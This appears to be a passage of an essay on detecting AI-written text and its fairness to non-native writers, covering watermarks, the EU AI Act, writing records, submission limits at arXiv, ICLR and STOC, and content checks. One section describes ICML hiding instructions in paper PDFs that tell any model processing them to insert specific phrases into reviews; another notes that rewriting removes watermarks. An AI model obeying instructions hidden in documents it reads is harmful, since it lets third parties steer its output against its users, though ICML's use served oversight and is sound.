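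Google has used SynthID-Text in its Gemini products since 2024. Anthropic went further than the law required by watermarking text worldwide, and users can't turn the watermark off. A chemist in Japan who has Claude translate her paper will therefore get watermarked English even if she never deals with a European journal. By September 2026, Nemecek and colleagues had found no company that reported its results separately for different languages or groups of users, so OpenAI's concern about non-native speakers remains untested on the systems people use.

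Access to the checkers is also unequal. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that the company's checker is in private preview for eligible organisations, including educational ones. A university may be able to check a student's essay when the student can't check it before handing it in. Nemecek and colleagues object that the company will also set the threshold and settle disputes, so someone can challenge a wrong result only with the help of the company that produced it.

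### What a missing mark proves

Failing to find a watermark is very little evidence that a person wrote the text, because each company has its own key and many models add no watermark. Anthropic's checker can't identify text from Gemini, and it may miss the watermark in short or factual passages. Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two small models, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The checker detected 39% of watermarked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56–59% at 400 tokens, but did barely better than chance on computer code. The deployed systems may do better, but outsiders can't test them.

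Detection rates can also depend on the language. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) examines six watermarks in eleven languages to test whether speakers of each get the same protection from AI-generated text. Nemecek and colleagues report that such evaluations have produced uneven results.

Rewriting AI-generated text weakens its watermark and can remove it. A student who wants to hide a generated essay therefore has a reason to rewrite it or choose a model without a watermark. A scientist who thinks her use of AI is proper has no reason to do either, so the paragraphs she polished with AI may be easier to identify than the student's essay.

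### The European rules

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI in the EU to mark its output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. Systems on the market before that date get a transition period. Anthropic has since added watermarks to many of its older models.

The article makes an exception where a system performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or doesn't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. This clearly covers correcting a few verb endings. Translation is harder to place because it replaces every word while trying to preserve the meaning. But the exception limits only what companies must do, so they can mark more text than the law requires. A watermark that works word by word also can't distinguish exempt edits from other generated text by their purpose. A non-native writer's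 corrected text may therefore still carry a mark.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply. The European Commission's AI Office issued the final version in June 2026, and about 190 organisations had signed it by August, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The code accepts watermarking as one technique and commits signatories to provide a way to detect their marks. According to Nemecek and colleagues, it doesn't specify an agreed accuracy test or an independent auditor.

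A separate part of Article 50 covers visible labels. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This exception makes the rule more generous to AI-assisted writers than many of the platforms' rules. Neither part requires a university or journal to punish a writer whose text carries a mark.

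Companies can also attach a signed label to a file. Anthropic does this for images using the open standard C2PA, and anyone can check the signature. OpenAI argued in 2024 that cryptographic signatures would produce no false positives, which would be an advantage over watermarks. But a signature attached to a document is lost when someone copies the text into a submission form. A correct signature could also mislead a reader if a model had only converted or proofread the file.

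### ICML's hidden phrases

The machine-learning conference ICML used a different kind of watermark in 2026 to catch reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to. The organisers hid instructions in each submitted paper's PDF that told any model processing it to include two specific phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion.

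ICML found that 506 reviewers had submitted 795 reviews that broke the agreement, about 1% of all reviews. Of these reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, who review papers as a condition of submitting their own, and ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to them. The conference also removed 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half their reviews.

ICML's organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000. That figure covers all the reviews that had to be written without AI, whereas the similar false-positive rate Pangram has reported applies to each text.

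That calculation accounts for coincidence but not for other innocent explanations. A reviewer who noticed the hidden instruction and quoted it in a complaint would have used both phrases without help from a model. ICML's manual checks helped rule out such cases. A teacher who copied the method would need to check just as carefully, because a blind student's screen reader might read the hidden instruction aloud as part of the assignment.

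The penalties were fairer because reviewers had said in advance which of ICML's two policies they preferred, and the policy had warned them that violations could get their own papers rejected. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to follow the strict one, so a non-native English speaker could ask to keep using AI for help with English. The choice was not completely free, since anyone who co-authored a paper that required strict reviewing had to be willing to review under the same rule.

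Because the instructions were in the paper, the method was also unlikely to catch a reviewer who wrote her own review and gave a model only that text to polish. It was better suited to catching reviewers who gave a model the whole paper and copied its answer. ICML nevertheless said it was not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. Breaking an explicit promise is a good reason for a penalty, but rejecting a paper also punishes co-authors who may have known nothing about the review.

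The organisers acknowledged that their method was easy to avoid and would catch only careless use, especially as people knew about it for almost the whole review period. It gave strong evidence against the reviewers it caught but did not clear the others.

### What writing records prove

A person can also defend herself with a record of how she wrote the text. The simplest is a version history, which programs such as Google Docs save automatically. A more detailed record is a keystroke log, which contains each key press, deletion and pause. Authorship-tracking products such as Grammarly Authorship and Turnitin Clarity turn such data into a report that helps a teacher see which passages a student typed and which she pasted.

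People who compose a text usually hesitate, go back and change their minds. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) explains that traces of this are largely absent or look very different when someone pastes in a generated essay or copies it out by hand. The paper describes these traces as especially useful in supervised or computer-based exams, where everyone writes in the same program and detailed logs are available.

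A term paper is harder to judge because students write in many different ways. An edit history with abandoned paragraphs and weeks of revision is strong evidence that a student worked on the wording herself. It doesn't show where her ideas came from, since she may have asked a model for the argument before she began typing. A single large paste is even more ambiguous because it could be a chatbot's essay or her own draft from another program.

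A missing writing record is also stronger evidence against some people than others. Suppose 90% of students who hand in generated essays have no convincing record. If 10% of honest students who draft online lack one, a missing record is nine times as common among those who cheat as among these honest students. But if half of honest students who draft on paper or in another language lack one, it is only 1.8 times as common among those who cheat. A teacher who treats a missing record the same way in both honest groups will wrongly suspect a much larger share of the second.

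The before-and-after drafts that NeurIPS requested from some authors are more useful to people who openly used AI, because an editor can compare the two versions to see what the model added. If an author's original draft already contains the results, argument and caveats, that is good evidence that the model changed only the language. A dishonest author could have a model write the "before" draft too, so earlier versions, dates and laboratory notes would make the evidence stronger.

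Comparing drafts takes much longer than running a detector. If the first draft is in Japanese, an editor who can't read Japanese also needs a colleague who can, or another machine translation.

### What writing records cost

Detailed writing records reveal more than who wrote a text. A keystroke log could show that a student worked at three in the morning, spent an hour on one paragraph and deleted a sentence about her family. Typing rhythms can also help identify a person. A university that collected logs from everyone would be monitoring thousands of honest students to have evidence about the few it later accuses. It could better protect students' privacy by letting them keep their own records and hand over the relevant parts only if there is a dispute.

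Some disabled writers produce writing records that look suspicious. Dictation software can insert a whole sentence at once, which may resemble pasting. Word prediction reduces the number of keystrokes, and a tremor changes their timing. A required writing program may work badly with a screen reader. Companies could test their products with people who write in these ways, but a university would still need to accept other evidence from anyone the software doesn't suit.

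What a writing record shows also depends on how the person works. Someone who drafts by hand and then types a clean copy leaves a record much like that of someone copying out a generated essay. If a student thinks through her argument in Vietnamese and translates it afterwards, the text of her English document may appear all at once. She could keep photographs of her notes and dated copies of her Vietnamese draft, but only if she knows early enough that she may need them. Requiring her to compose in English in an approved program would produce a clearer record, but would probably make her essay worse.

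Writing records therefore work best as one kind of evidence a writer can offer. A university can reasonably require a particular kind of evidence for a supervised exam, or for a course that announces the requirement at the start and provides alternatives. It has much less reason to count a missing writing record against a student who wrote her essay before anyone asked for one.

### Tool use and abuse in the four test cases

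| Case | Watermark check | Writing record | Does this show abuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student writes a term paper unaided in her second language | No mark, apart from rare errors | Drafts can support her account | There is no abuse to show |
| Scientist has a model polish her paper | Possibly a mark | Her first draft can show that the results and argument are hers | No, though she may have broken the journal's rule |
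| Student hands in a generated essay as his own | A mark, if the model adds one and enough of it remains | Perhaps one large paste, or steady typing with few changes | Only together with the rules and purpose of the assignment |
| Operator posts fake product reviews | Perhaps a mark | The site is unlikely to get one | No, because the deception is about using the products |

The student who writes without AI gains most from a switch to watermarks, because her English would no longer make a false positive much more likely. The absence of a watermark still can't clear her completely, since a teacher who suspects her can say she used a model that doesn't add one, so her drafts are better evidence.

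The watermark is the least helpful of these checks for the scientist. If she had a model translate her whole paper, the watermark could be as strong as the one in the cheating student's essay. An editor could tell the two cases apart by reading her original draft and asking what each text was supposed to show, but not from the watermark score.

Even a strict demand for writing records wouldn't stop the fake reviews, because hired typists could supply a perfect keystroke log with every one.

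## Reputation checks and content checks

A review site could deal with the hired typists through a reputation check, such as limiting how much each account can post, or a content check, such as finding out whether anyone used the products. Neither requires knowing who or what wrote the reviews.

### How a limit makes abuse expensive

Suppose it takes an hour to set up an account that a review site will accept. An operator who can post 100 reviews before the site bans him spends 36 seconds of setup on each review. If new accounts can post only two reviews, he spends 30 minutes on each. An honest customer with one review to post spends the whole hour on it in both cases.

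Endorsements and identity checks make an account harder to get, while submission limits restrict what someone can do with it. Limits therefore usually do less harm to newcomers. A limit of two submissions doesn't affect someone who wants to make only one, but a demanding entry check could stop them from submitting at all.

### What happened at arXiv

arXiv, an online repository where researchers post papers before peer review, has tried both. Until January 2026, a first-time author could qualify with an academic email address alone. New authors now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author, Gault (2026) reports. On 1 October, arXiv also limited everyone to two submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time.

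The endorsement rule didn't stop the growth in submissions. arXiv received 40,363 in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. They generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five submissions. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) calls the new limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

Submissions reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, so the daily average rose by only about 1%. One month of data isn't enough to tell whether the author cap slowed the growth.

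The total is also a poor measure of success, and waiting times would be a better one. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers, which could delay other people's work by days or weeks. The limit could shorten those delays even if the total keeps rising because more people submit one paper each.

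Teams can also easily avoid the limit, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper. Telescoper (2026), a science blogger, therefore expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Six co-authors could submit 12 papers a month between them, while someone working alone could submit two.

Avasthi (2026), a scientist who had Claude organise her complaints into a blog post and then revised the draft, objects that the number of volunteer moderators now determines how much science gets published. She also notes that rejected submissions count towards the limit. This discourages careless submissions, but it also means that a newcomer loses half her monthly allowance if a moderator wrongly rejects her first paper. Her objection is strong for laboratories that really do produce results every week, but a non-native writer who posts one or two papers a year loses nothing and may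 get a faster decision.

### The cost to newcomers

The machine-learning conference ICLR has published figures on authors without a record. In 2026, about 20% of its submissions had no author on the programme committee. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. Lack of a record was therefore some evidence that a paper was weaker, but many of these papers were excellent.

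Suppose the acceptance rates were 15% and 30%. ICLR had about 20,000 submissions that year, so around 4,000 came from teams without a committee member. About 3,000 of those would have gone to review, and 450 would have been accepted. A ban on such teams would have excluded all 450 of these papers.

Under ICLR's milder rule for 2027, each author can submit only one paper with no author qualified to review for the conference. In 2026, about 40% of the papers without a committee member had authors who submitted several such papers, so the rule would not have affected most of them. ICLR also limits each author to 20 papers, partly to stop people from getting around the first rule by adding the same qualified co-author to all their papers. Fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 in 2026.

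ICLR acknowledges that the rule could encourage senior researchers to accept "gift authorships" on work they didn't contribute to. A newcomer with a well-known supervisor already has a qualified co-author, but one without such contacts may have to give a stranger unearned credit or hold back a good second paper. Researchers who have published only in other fields also count as new.

ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for conferences on language technology, has gone further. Of roughly 17,000 submissions in May 2026, 38% came from authors with no available publication record, according to its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026). Since October, submissions that don't come with a qualified reviewer or chair have entered a lottery for whatever reviewing capacity is left.

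The lottery gives a researcher in Dhaka the same chance as one in Boston, regardless of their English. But someone who enters 20 generated papers gets 20 times as many chances as an honest newcomer who enters one. The lottery works much better with a limit on entries per author.

Even a routine identity check can be harder for authors without an institution. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) warn in *Preparing for FAccT 2027* that the submission system may take a couple of weeks to verify these authors. The notice appeared on 15 October and recommended that they create an account by the next day. An author who missed it could have been unable to submit a finished paper on time.

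Some open-source software projects use vouching. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool called Vouch in early 2026 that lets a project accept contributions only from people its maintainers have approved. Maintainers can also block people, and projects can share their lists. With shared lists, a trusted programmer doesn't have to introduce herself to each project, but one maintainer's mistake can spread to other projects.

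The figures from these venues don't separate native from non-native writers, so any extra burden on non-native writers is an inference. The inference is reasonable where few local researchers have published in English and can endorse others. But connections probably matter more than language. A Korean student in a famous laboratory can ask her supervisor for an endorsement, while a native speaker working alone may know nobody who can give one. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher alleges that arXiv's endorsement rule has a disparate impact and that arXiv replied "we cannot make exceptions" to a request for a disability accommodation. This is one side of a single dispute, but a venue that requires an endorser plainly needs some other route for people who can't find one.

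### Explaining the work aloud

For 2027, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limits each author to five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. To test understanding, STOC also requires a 20–30 minute video for each submission in which at least one author explains the work. Everyone may use language models. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the reason for the rules is that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or its field. Such authors would make poor speakers at a conference where researchers come to learn from each other.

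The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. STOC's public list reached 1,665 before the videos were due. The limit of five evidently didn't keep numbers down, although there might have been more submissions without it. The video requirement could have a larger effect, because the conference treats a paper without a video as withdrawn.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let authors use AI to prepare slides and organise the talk, but a visible human author must present it. Reviewers don't have to watch the talk, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits.

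This last rule is risky for second-language speakers. A reviewer could mistake hesitation, a strong accent or simple vocabulary for weak understanding. The instructions rule out judging a talk on its production quality, but not on the speaker's fluency. It would be safer to let reviewers reject a paper if the talk gets the proof wrong or leaves out its main idea, and to tell them to ignore the speaker's English.

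A recording is still easier for her than a live interview, which puts more pressure on someone who needs time to find the right words. She can rehearse, start again after a mistake and read from notes, and a more confident co-author can present instead. The same features make a recording easier to fake than live answers, since an author could read out a script that a model wrote. STOC lets authors ask the chair for exceptions, and a short written exchange about the proof might suit some of them better.

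Making the video also takes time. In *The STOC Video*, Huiberts (2026) describes spending half a week on a polished talk for the 2026 conference. STOC doesn't ask for that much polish in 2027, but someone presenting in a second language may need several takes to record even a plain talk. Watching 1,665 videos of 25 minutes each would take about 690 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members if only one person watched each video.

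Using a model to grade the talks would save time but could introduce a new bias. In *Accent bias*, Schlosser (2026) reports on a University of Washington study in which models from Google and OpenAI gave Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower scores than American and British speakers reading the same script. A conference that wanted automated help could give the model a corrected transcript instead of the recording.

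### Signs of neglect and signs of style

Content checks can start with faults unrelated to how someone writes. In August 2025, English-language Wikipedia adopted a speedy-deletion criterion for AI-generated pages that nobody had reviewed. Speedy deletion lets an administrator remove a page without the usual discussion, so the criterion requires signs that any reasonable review would have caught. These include text meant for the person using the model (such as "Here is your Wikipedia article"), references to nonexistent works, and citations to works unrelated to the subject. Stylistic habits alone don't justify deleting a page under this criterion.

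arXiv has a similar rule for research papers. Authors risk a year's suspension if there is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", its scientific director told CERN Courier (2026). Examples include invented references and a model's leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers.

A non-native writer can avoid penalties under these rules by checking her references and rereading the paper before she submits it. A rule about style is much harder for her to follow, because she may not know which of her habits look artificial.

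Still, the rules can penalize someone whose use of AI was otherwise legitimate. Suppose writers leave a stray comment from the model in one of every 1,000 paragraphs they polish with AI. A non-native speaker who polishes 30 paragraphs has about a 3% chance of leaving at least one in her paper, compared with 0.3% for a native speaker who polishes three. Leaving "Here is a smoother version" above a sound paragraph is embarrassing, but it doesn't mislead readers about the evidence as an invented reference does. Asking the writer to correct it would be fairer than suspending her for a year.

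Google's 2024 policy on scaled content abuse prohibits producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than to help people, "no matter how it's created". Hired typists who fill a site with worthless pages break this rule, while a bakery that has a model translate its own useful pages does not. Google reported in April 2024 that the policy and related ranking changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%. Google's own figure does not measure how many useful sites lost readers by mistake.

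Mass production is often easier to detect from patterns across posts than from any single text. One review of a kettle may look normal, but the site has good reason to investigate if the same account reviews 300 products in a night, or if 40 accounts repeat the same invented story about a broken handle. It can detect these patterns however fluent the writers are.

### Mistakes in reference checks

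An automatic reference check can also be wrong. Suppose software fails to find 1% of real English-language references and 10% of real Vietnamese ones because its databases cover Vietnamese journals and books less well.

| References in the paper | Chance that the software fails to find at least one real reference |
|---|---|
| 40 in English | 33% |
| 30 in English and 10 in Vietnamese | 74% |

These rates are invented, but they show why a missing database entry shouldn't automatically lead to a penalty. Such a penalty would burden people who cite work in their own language, even if their English is perfect.

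The author can answer this accusation by sending a scan of the book or a link to the journal, and an editor can settle the matter in minutes. A student accused because of a detector's percentage has no claim that specific to disprove.

### The cost of checking

A model can produce a paper much faster than an expert can review it. ICLR points out that checking whether a paper is correct can take a huge amount of work, and that judging its significance is a matter of taste. According to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research-integrity experts welcomed arXiv's rule on invented references but warned that it might be impossible to enforce at scale.

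This is a serious objection to reviewing everything in full, but a weaker one to random checks with a substantial penalty. Suppose arXiv thoroughly checked the references in a random 10% of submissions. An author who submitted two papers with invented references every month would have a 92% chance of being caught within a year, while one who submitted a single such paper would have a 10% chance. The checks would fall mostly on people who submit a lot, regardless of their writing style.

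Institutions can also start with automated checks, using software to look for duplicated text and missing references in every paper so that people examine only the problems it finds. ACL Rolling Review's requirement to supply a reviewer is another response to the workload, because it offsets some of the reviewing labour each submission uses. But even with these measures, it still takes considerable effort to judge a competent paper that contains nothing important.

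### Accurate text written by a model

Content checks for signs of carelessness will also catch less as models improve. The Next Web expects arXiv's rule to catch the most careless authors but miss papers with plausible false claims, invented data or fluent but empty prose. A good model can now supply real references and a correct proof, so even a thorough reviewer may find nothing wrong.

Whether that is a failure depends on why the reader wanted the paper. A mathematician who needs a theorem can use it if the proof is correct, whoever wrote it. FAccT has moved in this direction. In 2026 it prohibited authors from generating text with language models but allowed disclosed help with grammar and fluency. For 2027, authors can use AI to create content if they disclose it appropriately and take full responsibility for the work. A non-native writer who has a model rewrite her draft no longer has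 to prove that the model only corrected her English.

Checking a product review for accuracy isn't enough, because a model could write a believable review of a kettle from its specifications. Every checkable detail might be true, but the review would falsely imply that somebody had used the kettle. A site could instead check whether the reviewer's account bought it, which costs an honest customer little but would be expensive for an operator with hundreds of products to review. The site should also accept a receipt from another shop or allow unverified reviews with a label, since some honest reviewers received the product as a gift.

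### Supervised and oral assessment

Checking an essay's quality cannot show whether the student did the work. A generated history essay can have excellent sources and a sound argument, but a teacher can learn little about the student from it. A weak essay isn't good evidence of honesty either, because a student can ask an AI to write one.

Supervision deals with this more directly. If students write in a room on computers without access to a model, the teacher knows how the work was produced and doesn't need to judge its style. But supervised exams usually limit the time, which can penalise slow readers and writers. A three-hour history exam based on a long article would partly measure reading speed, and Amano and colleagues' survey showed how much slower reading can be in a second language. The teacher could hand out the article a week before the exam, allow extra time and ignore grammar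 mistakes that don't obscure the argument.

An exam also can't replace every essay, because students need weeks to learn how to research a difficult question. They could write the essay at home and then discuss it with the teacher, or answer a short supervised question that depends on having understood it. A student who knows her own argument should be able to explain why she preferred one source to another, even in simple English. If speaking makes her anxious, she could write her answers in the room instead.

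Ten minutes with each of 200 students would take about 33 hours. A department could choose a quarter of them at random, which would take a little over eight hours. A student who handed in eight generated essays during his degree would have a 90% chance of having to discuss at least one. He might prepare well enough to pass, but only by learning the material, which is part of the essay's purpose.

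Another advantage of selecting students at random, rather than because their work looks suspicious, is that being called in is no evidence of dishonesty. A non-native writer with an unusual style therefore has no more to fear from the process than anyone else in the class.

### The four test cases

| Case | Reputation check | Content check |
|---|---|---|
| Student writes a term paper unaided in her second language | Of little use, because the university already knows her | The paper may pass; a fair oral or supervised test can support her account |
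| Scientist has a model polish her paper | A limit rarely affects her, but she may need an endorser for her first paper | She passes if the results and references hold up |
| Student hands in a generated essay as his own | Of little use, since he may have a clean record | The essay may pass; an oral or supervised test is more likely to expose him |
| Operator posts fake product reviews | Limits and purchase checks make each review expensive | Single reviews may pass, but the pattern across many can expose him |

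The scientist does much better under reputation and content checks than under a detector or a watermark, because nobody counts the model's wording against her. If her journal bans AI editing, she has still broken its rule, but neither check would reveal that. A defender of the ban would call this a failure, while someone who thinks the ban is unfair would see it as the checks' main advantage.

The two students need a different kind of check from the other two. A university that read every essay more carefully but never tested what students knew could still give the cheat a higher grade than the honest student.

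### Using a detector to decide what to check

An institution that can't check everything might use a detector to choose which texts to examine first, with no penalty for being flagged. An editor would then check a flagged paper's references, data and argument, and accept it if they held up. If she rejected it anyway because it sounded artificial, the content check would have had no effect on the decision.

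Checking the content of flagged papers protects most people who are wrongly flagged, but they still get more scrutiny. For example, a journal might receive 1,000 papers by native speakers and 1,000 by non-native speakers, all written without AI. In each group, 10% contain a faulty reference. A detector wrongly flags 1% of the first group and 5% of the second, and the journal checks only the flagged papers.

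| | Native speakers | Non-native writers |
|---|---|---|
| Papers checked | 10 | 50 |
| Faulty references found | 1 | 5 |
| Papers with faulty references missed | 99 | 95 |

A journal that rejected every flagged paper would wrongly reject 60. The content check clears 54 of them. But non-native writers still face five times as many investigations as native writers, and five non-native writers get into trouble for a mistake that is equally common in both groups.

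The journal's records would then seem to show that non-native writers are five times as likely to submit faulty references. An editor who didn't know how the journal had chosen which papers to check might conclude that the extra scrutiny was justified.

Running the automatic reference check on all 2,000 papers would avoid this. For checks that need a person, the journal could examine a random sample as well as the flagged papers, and use only the random sample to compare the groups. It could also set a deadline for clearing flagged papers, because an extra month's wait harms an honest author even if the editor finds nothing wrong.
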